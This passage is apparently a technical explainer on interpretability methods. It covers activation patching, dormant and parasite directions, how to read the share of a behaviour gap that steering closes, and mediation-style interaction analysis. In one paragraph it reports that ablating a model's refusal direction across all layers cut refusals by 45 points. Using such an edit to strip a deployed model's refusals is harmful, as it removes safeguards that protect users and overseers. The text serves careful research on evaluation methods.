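| Add 3 times the decoder direction | (1.8, 2.4) | 1.8 |
| Add 3/0.6 times the decoder direction | (3, 4) | 3 |
| Search for any edit that gives the right value | for example, (3, 0) | 3 |

If the model's answer depends on the second coordinate, the bottom edit has no effect, even though it sets the latent to the right value, because later layers take the activation as input, not the latent's value.

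Che and Li found a difference of this kind with the agreement latents. For the results in the table, they added the requested changes along the decoder directions, as in the top row of the example. They also searched for an edit that made the encoder return almost exactly the requested values. This matched the values far more closely than the first method, but installation fell from 0.95 to 0.80 and rescue from 0.88 to 0.56. Removal barely changed, from 0.95 to 0.98.

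Both edits made the model prefer the intended verb in about 99 per cent of pairs, but the average error in the logit difference was 0.60 with the decoder directions and 1.48 with the search. An installation result therefore depends on how the edit is made as well as on which latents are used. Counting only how often the model preferred the intended verb would have hidden the difference between the two edits.

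The choice of tokens and layers can matter even more. When Che and Li replaced the refusal direction's value at one token in one layer with its value from prompts that the model should answer, refusals fell by 6 points. Ablating the same direction at every token in every layer lowered them by 45 points. So if removing a direction at one site has little effect, the model may still rely heavily on it elsewhere.

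### Dormant pathways

Copying a natural value into a model guarantees that the feature's value is one the model produces. But the rest of the activation still comes from a different input, and the combination may never occur on ordinary text.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe how such a combination can mislead. They distinguish two kinds of direction:

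- A disconnected direction takes different values on the two inputs, but nothing later in the model responds to it.
- A dormant direction takes the same value on both inputs, but would change the output if its value changed.

Copying a value along either the disconnected direction or the dormant direction alone doesn't change the output. Copying a value along the direction halfway between them does, even though neither direction normally carries the information from the input to the output. The value along the halfway direction differs between the inputs because of its disconnected component, and changing that value affects the output through its dormant component.

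Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x. It computes three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and its output is 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. The first hidden value is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third does the work. Suppose we run the network on 1 and copy in the value from an input of 5 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2:

- The hidden values are (1, 0, 1) for the input 1 and (5, 0, 5) for the input 5.
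- Their components along the direction are 1/√2 and 5/√2, a difference of 4/√2.
- Adding 4/√2 times the direction to (1, 0, 1) gives (3, 2, 1).
- The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

The network behaves exactly as if its input had been 5. The value along the direction is natural, because the input 5 produces it, but the second hidden value is 0 for every input.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, on the same name task as Li and Janson. They found two directions with distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to find a direction along which copying values changes the output as intended. One was in the hidden activation of a feed-forward layer that earlier work had found to contribute little to this task. That activation has 3,072 entries, and the layer reduces them to 768, so at least three quarters of its dimensions are disconnected. The other direction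 was in the residual stream after the same layer. A fall of 100 per cent means that the model no longer prefers the right name on average.

| Copied values | Fall in the logit difference | Answers switched to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in it | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
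| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Removing the disconnected part eliminated most of the effect in the feed-forward layer, but most of the effect remained in the residual stream. Copying the feed-forward layer's whole activation, which is a state the layer does produce, slightly strengthened the preference for the right name. Makelov and colleagues argue that the residual stream, where Che and Li make all their edits, is less prone to the problem. A direction is less likely to be disconnected there because it would have to leave every later layer unaffected.

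### Whether the effect is an illusion

Makelov and colleagues call this effect an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), from the group that developed distributed alignment search, disagree. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, they regard it as a fact about how networks represent information. The directions along which activations naturally vary can include disconnected dimensions, so a genuine feature can have a disconnected part too.

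To support this, they apply the test to the third hidden value of the small network, which Makelov and colleagues present as the correct answer. Removing the disconnected part of its direction, (0, 0, 1), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Copying from 5 into 1 along this remaining part gives an output of only 1.8, so the test rejects the correct direction.

But that result depends on the length of the shortened direction. Makelov and colleagues define the copying operation for directions of length 1, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of about 0.45. When it is rescaled to length 1, the output is 5 and the correct direction passes. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would strengthen their objection, but it weakens it. The misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also passes once rescaled, because the network's output depends on only one combination of hidden values, and removing the disconnected part of either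 direction leaves that combination. The test therefore cannot distinguish good directions from bad ones in this network, so the example does little to resolve the disagreement.

Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. The feed-forward direction switched only 4.2 per cent of answers, which they read as a failure to find anything. They also point out that a logit difference can fall by half without changing an answer, as when the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had defended this measure by arguing that several components usually contribute to one answer, so a component that shifts half of the logit difference matters even if it cannot switch the answer alone. In a second experiment, on factual knowledge, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues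 note that such a direction may just produce the answer it was fitted to, and would probably fail on other facts.

The two groups largely agree on the measurements. In the reply's runs, the residual stream direction switched about 70 per cent of answers and the feed-forward direction about 4 per cent. The result for the whole activation is more useful than the argument over the word "illusion" for deciding whether the layer normally carries the information. If a direction has an effect that its whole component lacks, either the rest of the component normally cancels that effect or the edit has created a new one. In both cases, the direction's effect overstates what the component contributes on ordinary inputs.

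### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* (preprint; Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) extends the problem to directions that the model does use, but for different purposes. One direction separates the inputs by some property, and another steers the output. A method that learns its own way of copying values can join the two, making the property appear to control an unrelated output.

In their example, the gender of a sentence's subject seems to determine whether a model predicts a singular or plural verb, though English has no such rule. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, gender and number, and the model predicts a plural verb when the number coordinate is above zero. "The man next to the counter" gives (−1, −3) and "The woman next to the counter" gives (1, −3), so both get a singular verb.

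Copying a value with a general linear method has the form

x′ = x + (r · (s − x)) q

where x is the activation we edit, s is the activation we copy from, r is the direction along which we measure the difference, and q is the direction along which we write it. The only constraint is r · q = 1. If we choose r = (1, 0) and q = (1, 4), copying from the woman sentence into the man sentence adds 2 × (1, 4) and gives (1, 5). The verb becomes plural. The method has measured gender and written number.

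The method is more limited if it must measure and write along the same direction, as Che and Li do with their differences of means. If both directions are (1, 1)/√2, the same copy adds only (1, 1), which gives (0, −2), and the verb stays singular. Sutter and colleagues prove that parasite features can exist in this case too, but the inputs must lie much further apart along the first direction because the edit can't amplify the difference.

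Copying the value of a single latent is closer to the general method, because the encoder weights measure the difference and the decoder direction writes it. Che and Li's edit for a single latent has the form above, with r = w and q = v/g. Sutter and colleagues suggest that an autoencoder might combine unrelated directions in one latent, but they did not test this.

### How far parasite features occur in real models

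Sutter and colleagues trained two kinds of copying method to make gender control the verb. One measured and wrote along a single direction, and the other had slightly more freedom from an extra linear step on two coordinates. In the best layer of Qwen2-1.5B, the freer method made the intended verb about 17 times as likely relative to the other verb, compared with about 8 times for the single-direction method. In GPT-2 medium, the figures were about 12 for the freer method and about 13 for the single-direction method. So the single-direction method also found part of a feature that the model has no reason to compute.

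No researcher would seriously propose that gender controls verb number, and Che and Li's tests would not apply to that claim because there is no natural gap to explain. Addition is a more realistic case. A program adding 27 and 64 could record that the last digits sum to more than 9 and carry a 1 to the tens. A benchmark for interpretability methods includes the hypothesis that language models do the same. If they do, copying the "no carry" value into this sum should change the answer from 91 to 81.

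In Llama 3.1 8B, a single direction could not make the carry change the answer by 10, but the freer method succeeded in at least 96.6 per cent of cases. It also succeeded at least that often when Sutter and colleagues trained it to make the carry change the answer by each amount from 1 to 9. Correct addition does not involve a carry worth 3 or 7, so the success with 10 is poor evidence that they had found the real carry.

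They also examined what the model does at each point of the plane the method uses. For genuine subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B, singular sentences lie in the region where the model predicts singular verbs, and plural sentences lie in the region where it predicts plural verbs. For the carry, the two kinds of sum are separated along one diagonal but the answer changes along the other, so moving from one kind to the other within the natural range does not change the answer.

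Finally, they ablated the plane. Accuracy on addition was 98.8 per cent, compared with 99.1 per cent both without ablation and with random planes ablated. The drop is slightly larger than the usual variation between random planes, and later layers may have compensated for some of the loss. But the model can add almost as well without the plane. It may still represent the carry in some other way.

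This case also shows a limit of removal as a test. The learned method succeeds both when it copies "carry" into a sum without one and when it does the reverse, so a parasite feature can score highly on both installation and removal. Ablation and the other carry values raised the suspicion. In all these experiments, gradient descent shaped the direction to change the output in a chosen way. A difference of means is less likely to become a parasite because its calculation never uses the output. For a learned direction, a quick check is to train the same method on a relation the model cannot plausibly use and see whether it also succeeds there.

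## What closing part of a gap does and does not establish

Suppose that steering along a learned direction closes 40 per cent of a prediction gap, while random directions matched for length and disruption close almost none of it. This comparison shows that the effect depends on the direction of the edit. It does not establish that the feature explains 40 per cent of the behaviour, because several very different situations would give the same two results.

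### Five ways to close 40 per cent

| Possible explanation | Measurement that would identify it |
|---|---|
| The feature is one of several causes whose effects add up | Installing and removing its natural value each change the output by about 40 per cent of the gap, and installing the other causes too closes the rest |
| The feature is the whole cause, but the dose is too small | The edited value falls well short of the feature's value in the target condition, and the fraction approaches 1 as the dose makes up the difference |
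| The feature is the whole cause, but the learned direction is only roughly right | A better estimate of the direction closes more of the gap at the same length |
| The edit works through a pathway the model does not normally use | Natural values have little effect, or blocking the pathway in the target condition leaves the behaviour intact |
| The edit has its full effect on 40 per cent of inputs and none on the rest | The fractions for separate inputs cluster around 0 and 1 |

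An edit may close only part of a gap because the dose is too small or because the direction is poor, and a larger dose can close the rest in either case. Suppose the whole gap comes from an activation difference of 1 along a direction u, and the output is proportional to the activation's component along u. A dose of 0.4 along u closes 40 per cent of the gap. A dose of 1 along a learned unit direction whose cosine similarity with u is 0.4 closes the same share, but it also moves the activation by about 0.92 in unrelated directions. At a dose of 2.5, the learned direction closes the whole gap, and the unrelated movement grows to about 2.3.

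A dose-response curve that reaches 1 therefore doesn't prove that the direction was right. One check is to learn the direction again from separate examples. If both estimates have a cosine of 0.4 with u and their errors are unrelated, their cosine with each other will be only about 0.4², or 0.16. In Gupta and Gupta's experiment, steering closed 40 per cent of the gap at a dose of 30 and less at a higher dose, so too small a dose is unlikely to explain the remaining gap.

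Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) found both problems in models that generate images, in the preprint *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce outputs that earn a high score, had improved one version's PickScore, an estimate of which images people prefer, and made another better at writing requested text in an image. For each version, they averaged the changes in activations that training had caused and added these averages to the original model's activations. This closed 61.0 per cent of the PickScore gap and 21.5 per cent of the text gap.

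Vectors found by optimisation then closed over 90 per cent of both gaps, and comparing them with the averages shows why the averages fell short. For PickScore, the averages were mainly too short. Lengthening them to match the optimised vectors raised the fraction of the gap closed from 61 to 79 per cent. For text, the averages mostly pointed in the wrong direction. The part of the optimised vectors perpendicular to the averages kept 96 per cent of the optimised vectors' effect. The low fraction of 21.5 per cent was therefore almost no guide to how much a fixed edit at those sites could achieve.

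An unusual pathway is especially a concern when the dose is high. For instance, the unknown-entity latent that Che and Li tested clearly changed the model's behaviour only when set to a value beyond its natural range. A comparison with random directions would not have revealed this, because a direction can have a specific effect even outside its natural range.

Finally, the average share of a gap closed can hide large differences between inputs. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), a preprint, reports that about a quarter of prompts showed no meaningful change in logit difference at standard steering strengths. If steering did nothing to a quarter of prompts and closed 53 per cent of the gap on the others, the average would be about 40 per cent. Much stronger steering changed the logit difference on nearly all the prompts, but the text often became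 incoherent or went off topic.

When a behaviour is either present or absent, one response per prompt cannot show how its probability varies across prompts. A model that refuses every prompt 40 per cent of the time has the same overall refusal rate as one that always refuses 40 per cent of the prompts and never refuses the rest. To tell them apart, we have to sample several responses to each prompt or use a continuous measure such as a logit difference.

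### Two features, three models

Features can interact, and this more basic problem remains even with a perfect edit at the right dose. Three models, each with two features, a and b, can serve as an example. In each model, both features are 0 in the baseline and 1 in the target, and the output goes from 0 to 1, so the gap is 1.

| Output | Only a on | Only b on | Both on | Installing a closes | Removing a closes |
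|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4a + 0.6b | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1 if either feature is on | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 if both features are on | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Installing feature a means turning it on in the baseline, where feature b is off, and removing it means turning it off in the target, where b is on. When the two features' effects add, a has the same effect whether b is on or off, so both tests give 0.4. When either feature is enough to produce the output, installing a produces all of it, but removing a changes nothing because b is still on. When both features are needed, installing a has no effect, but removing it eliminates the output.

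The fractions for the two features add up to 1 only in the additive model. If either feature alone is enough, the fractions from installing each one add up to 2, and the fractions from removing each one add up to 0. If both are needed, the installation fractions add up to 0 and the removal fractions to 2.

The part of the gap that remains open is just as hard to interpret. Any output that depends on two binary features and is 0 when both are off has the form

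output = p·a + q·b + r·a·b

and since the output is 1 when both are on, p + q + r = 1. Installing a closes p, and removing it closes p + r. If installing a closes 0.4, we know only that q and r add up to 0.6. All of these models fit:

- With 0.4a + 0.6b, installing b alone closes 60 per cent.
- With 0.4a + 0.6ab, installing b alone closes nothing, and removing a eliminates the whole output.
- With 0.4a + b − 0.4ab, installing b alone closes the whole gap, and removing a changes nothing.

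The remaining 60 per cent of the gap therefore does not measure what other features contribute, and two partial results cannot simply be added. To measure the combined effect of a and b, we have to install both together.

With three features, a feature can matter even if installing it alone and removing it alone both have no effect. Suppose the output is 1 when at least two of the three features are on, and 0 otherwise. Installing one feature when all are off leaves the output at 0, and removing one when all are on leaves it at 1. Yet each feature changes the output when exactly one of the others is on.

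### The same patterns in larger networks

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe these three patterns as ADDER, OR and AND gates. To find the gates, they search the connections between a model's components twice, once by installation and once by removal. A connection that matters in both searches belongs to an ADDER gate. One that matters only under installation belongs to an OR gate, and one that matters only under removal belongs to an AND gate.

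The two searches need comparable thresholds. If one threshold is stricter, some additive connections will pass only the more lenient one and look like part of an AND or OR gate. The same problem arises with a single feature if the edit that installs it and the edit that removes it differ in quality.

Chen and colleagues found that OR gates usually link backup paths for the same function, while AND gates usually link paths for different functions that the task needs. A circuit needs only one branch of an OR gate to reproduce the full output, so even a circuit that closes the whole gap may leave out a path that could have performed the same function.

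Backups in real models tend to be incomplete. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work on the Hydra effect in which, when a component that adds 1 to a logit is removed, other components make up for about 0.7 of it. Removing a component therefore still reveals part of its contribution.

Fractions also overlap when one feature helps to produce another. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words. If we start from two random words and install the neuron's value, the model predicts "Prize", because that value already includes the head's contribution. Installing the head's output alone does nothing, since the second word is still wrong. Removing either one stops the model from predicting "Prize", so a removal test would attribute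 100 per cent of the effect to each, even though they are two steps of one computation.

In Meral and colleagues' image models, the fractions of the gap closed by separate interventions add up to much more than 1. These models process image tokens and text tokens in separate streams. For the version trained to write text, vectors that acted only on image tokens closed 91.4 per cent of the gap, and a small set that acted only on text tokens closed 89.5 per cent. Each set of vectors was enough to produce most of the improvement without the other, so we can't say that each stream is responsible for about 90 per cent of it.

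### Interactions and the proportion mediated

Statisticians who study mediation have a name for the term that separates installation from removal. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, explain a decomposition that splits a total effect into four parts. Let Yₓₘ be the outcome when the exposure is x and the mediator is m, and let M₀ and M₁ be the mediator's natural values without and with the exposure. The parts are:

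- Controlled direct effect = Y₁₀ − Y₀₀
- Reference interaction = (Y₁₁ − Y₁₀ − Y₀₁ + Y₀₀) × M₀
- Mediated interaction = (Y₁₁ − Y₁₀ − Y₀₁ + Y₀₀) × (M₁ − M₀)
- Pure indirect effect = (Y₀₁ − Y₀₀) × (M₁ − M₀)

In the models with two features, the exposure is the change from baseline to target, a is the mediator, and b changes along with the exposure. The mediator's baseline value, M₀, is 0, so there is no reference interaction.

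| Model | Controlled direct effect | Mediated interaction | Pure indirect effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4a + 0.6b | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Either feature suffices | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both features are needed | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Installation measures the pure indirect effect, while removal measures the pure indirect effect plus the mediated interaction. Subtracting the installation fraction from the removal fraction therefore gives the mediated interaction as a share of the gap. The general formula in *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* extends this to features that are not binary. For Che and Li's known–unknown directions, the difference is −0.82 in Llama and +0.34 in Gemma, so the mediated interaction is large relative to the gap in both models.

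Ikram and VanderWeele illustrate mediated interaction with acid reflux, which inflames the oesophagus and can lead to cancer. In their simplified account, the inflammation heals if the reflux stops, so it leads to cancer only while the reflux continues. This is like the model that needs both features. By contrast, infertility caused by high radiation exposure is a pure indirect effect, because the exposure can permanently damage the ovaries or testes, and the damage causes infertility even after the exposure has ended.

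The "proportion mediated" is usually the indirect effect divided by the total effect. If the exposure and mediator interact, it depends on which indirect effect we use. In the model where either feature suffices, the proportion mediated by a is 100 per cent if we use the pure indirect effect and 0 per cent if we include the interaction. The *Guide to Decomposition of Causal Effects Into Mediation, Interaction, and Direct Effects* notes that traditional mediation methods avoid this ambiguity by assuming no such interaction. Romanescu derives an exact distribution for the fraction mediated, but only for linear models. Neural networks do not generally satisfy either assumption.

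Measuring the indirect effect by removal guarantees that it and the direct effect add up to the total, but it doesn't get rid of the interaction. *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* (Ban, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) studies how models judge whether "Mia and Lin laughed" implies "Mia laughed", and how that judgment changes with a verb phrase such as "pushed a rock", which two people can do together. It uses a removal measure of this kind, based on log odds, so its indirect effect includes any interaction. In the model where either feature suffices, such a measure gives an indirect effect of 0 and a direct effect of 1, which add up to the total even though installing feature a alone would produce the whole output.

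Ban and colleagues also write that the most influential 1 per cent of neurons were sufficient for the full effect in two of their models. By their definition, this means that the effect disappeared when those neurons went back to their old values. That shows the effect depended on those neurons. Showing sufficiency would require installing the neurons' new values and checking that the full effect appears.

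### When a fitted vector closes almost the whole gap

A high fraction leaves little of the gap to explain, but whether it avoids these problems depends largely on where the edit came from. Meral and colleagues' optimised vectors closed 90.0 to 96.3 per cent of the gap in six image models, and 89.8 to 111.9 per cent in two video models. The same vectors were used for every prompt, every token in a stream and every random starting image.

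To find the vectors, the team added noise to images that the trained model had generated and had both models predict how to remove it. They then adjusted the vectors until the original model's predictions matched the trained model's as closely as possible. The fitting did not use the reward, and the final test used new prompts.

Optimisation searched all possible vectors at these sites for those that best imitated the target. Its success shows that some fixed edit can produce most of the improvement, which is surprising for a skill such as writing whatever words the prompt requests. It does not show that reinforcement learning made the same edit. The average activation changes that training caused closed only 12 to 79 per cent of the gaps, and for text they pointed mostly in different directions from the optimised vectors. The paper's title equates this kind of training with steering, which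 is a stronger claim than the fitting experiment supports.

A high fraction also does not prove that the original model already had the ability, because fitted vectors can carry new information from the model they are fitted to imitate. Meral and colleagues tested this with models that had learned, through other training, to draw six fictional people whom the original model could not draw. The fitted vectors still recovered 68 to 83 per cent of the improvement in likeness. An adapter with the same number of parameters, whose edits could vary with the input, recovered more. For the image models trained by reinforcement learning, such an adapter had no detectable advantage over the fitted vectors.

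Two further experiments provide better evidence because they don't rely on imitation alone. The team used reinforcement learning to train only the vectors, starting from zero and without access to the trained model. These vectors closed 104.6 per cent of the text gap and 103.6 per cent of the PickScore gap. A fixed edit is therefore enough to reach the full reward in these two cases, and reinforcement learning can find it.

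The other experiment compared the routes by which the steered and trained models improve. The vectors for text tokens can affect the image only if image tokens take information from text tokens through attention. When Meral and colleagues replaced that information with the original model's, the steered models kept only 20.5 per cent of their improvement in text and 10.5 per cent of their improvement in PickScore. The models trained in the ordinary way kept 26.4 and 24.5 per cent. Both kinds of model therefore rely heavily on this route. We learn much more about what training did from this result than from the fraction of the gap closed, though two different changes could still use the same route.

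### Hybrid models that reason

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about language models in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, presented at ICML. They compare base models with "thinking models", which are trained further to work through a problem before answering. They claim that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning skills that the base model already has.

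They first trained a small sparse autoencoder on the thinking model's reasoning, which gave 5 to 15 categories of reasoning step. For each category, they optimised a vector in the base model. They then built a hybrid that writes each token as follows:

- Both models predict the next token. If they agree, the hybrid uses that token.
- If they disagree, the autoencoder identifies the category from the thinking model's activation.
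- The hybrid adds that category's vector to the base model's activation, at a strength set by a small network, and the base model predicts the token again.

The table gives the percentage of the accuracy gap that the hybrid closed on three sets of maths problems. "Distilled" models learned by imitating another model's written reasoning.

| Thinking model | GSM8K | MATH500 | Other held-out maths problems |
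|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, 0.5B | 83.0 | 95.3 | 107.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, 1.5B | 71.3 | 82.7 | 88.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, 7B | 87.8 | 49.7 | 49.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, 32B | 93.6 | 59.8 | 49.2 |
| Distilled, 1.5B | −3.0 | 5.7 | −8.5 |
| Distilled, 8B | −3.4 | 1.2 | −5.5 |
| Distilled, 14B | 22.2 | 18.3 | 15.4 |
| Distilled, 32B | 31.8 | 14.8 | 12.5 |
| Distilled, then reinforcement learning, 32B | 29.1 | 14.3 | 16.3 |

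Venhoff and colleagues report that roughly 76 per cent of the gap was closed for reinforcement learning and 11 per cent for distillation. The four distilled models average 8.5 per cent, and the average reaches about 11 only if it includes the model with both kinds of training. The 76 per cent figure averages the fractions for individual comparisons. Dividing the total improvement by the total gap gives 73 per cent, which is lower because some of the highest fractions come from the smallest gaps. In the two larger models trained by reinforcement learning, about half of the gap remained open on the last set of problems.

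The contrast between the two kinds of training is still large. The two 32B models are the best comparison because they share a base model and reach similar accuracy. The hybrid closed 93.6 per cent of the GSM8K gap for one and 31.8 per cent for the other.

The implications for the base model are less clear, because the thinking model is involved in both training and testing. The vectors are trained to make the base model predict the thinking model's next token wherever the two disagree. During the test, the thinking model runs alongside the base model, identifies each disagreement and supplies the category. The hybrid therefore has continual guidance from a model that is better at maths.

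The control experiments show how much some of these parts matter. For the 1.5B and 32B models trained by reinforcement learning, the full method closed about 77 per cent of the gap, averaged over two benchmarks. With random vectors of the same length, that figure fell to −28 and −13 per cent, but this baseline is easy to beat because the network that sets the strength was trained on other vectors. Choosing one of the learned vectors at random still closed 20 to 28 per cent, so between a quarter and just over a third of the improvement did not require the right category.

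Venhoff and colleagues also argue that steering only 5 to 12 per cent of tokens provides too little information to simply push the model towards correct answers. But changing very few tokens can improve accuracy without supplying any answers. In the preprint *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train one vector in the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The vector closed more than half of the gap to full training on maths benchmarks, mainly by making the model start its answer with "To".

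Adding the single word "To" to the end of each prompt raised the unsteered model's accuracy by 10 to 11 percentage points, which is about three quarters of the vector's gain and more than a third of the gap. This supports the idea that the base model has unused ability, but it also shows that a vector can close much of a gap without representing a kind of reasoning.

Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the fractions for distilled models may be low because their optimisation failed to find good vectors, rather than because the base model lacks the skills. Although a high fraction proves that a suitable edit exists, a low fraction doesn't rule one out, as Meral and colleagues' averages for text showed.

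The hybrid experiments only add vectors to the base model, so they do not test whether the thinking model itself depends on the categories. To test that, we would have to remove the corresponding directions from the thinking model and see whether its accuracy falls towards the base model's.

### The strongest claim for each pattern of evidence

The claims below assume that the edits reached the intended values, the gap is clearly different from zero, and the test inputs were not used to choose the feature or dose. Each claim applies only to the site and kinds of input tested.

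| Evidence | Strongest claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Steering closes 40 per cent, and random directions close almost none | This direction can move the output towards the target, and most edits of the same size cannot |
| Installing the natural value closes 40 per cent | The feature's normal change is enough to produce 40 per cent of the gap when everything else stays at baseline |
| Installation and removal both close 40 per cent | The feature accounts for 40 per cent of the gap from either starting point, with no interaction on average |
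| Installation closes most of the gap and removal little | The feature can produce the behaviour, but the model can also produce it without the feature |
| Installation closes little of the gap and removal most | The behaviour depends on the feature, which needs something else that changes with it |
| Installation and removal both close most of the gap | The feature's normal change is nearly enough for the behaviour, and the behaviour depends on it, provided the edit uses a pathway that is active on ordinary inputs |
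| Installation and removal both close almost none | The feature has little effect by itself in either condition, though it may matter in combination with others |
| A vector fitted to imitate the target closes most of the gap | Some edit of this form can reproduce most of the difference between the models |
| A fitted vector closes most of the gap, and blocking one route undoes most of both its effect and the effect of training | The edit and the training rely on the same route, though they may change different things along it |
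| A fitted vector closes little of the gap | This fitting method did not find a good edit at this site |
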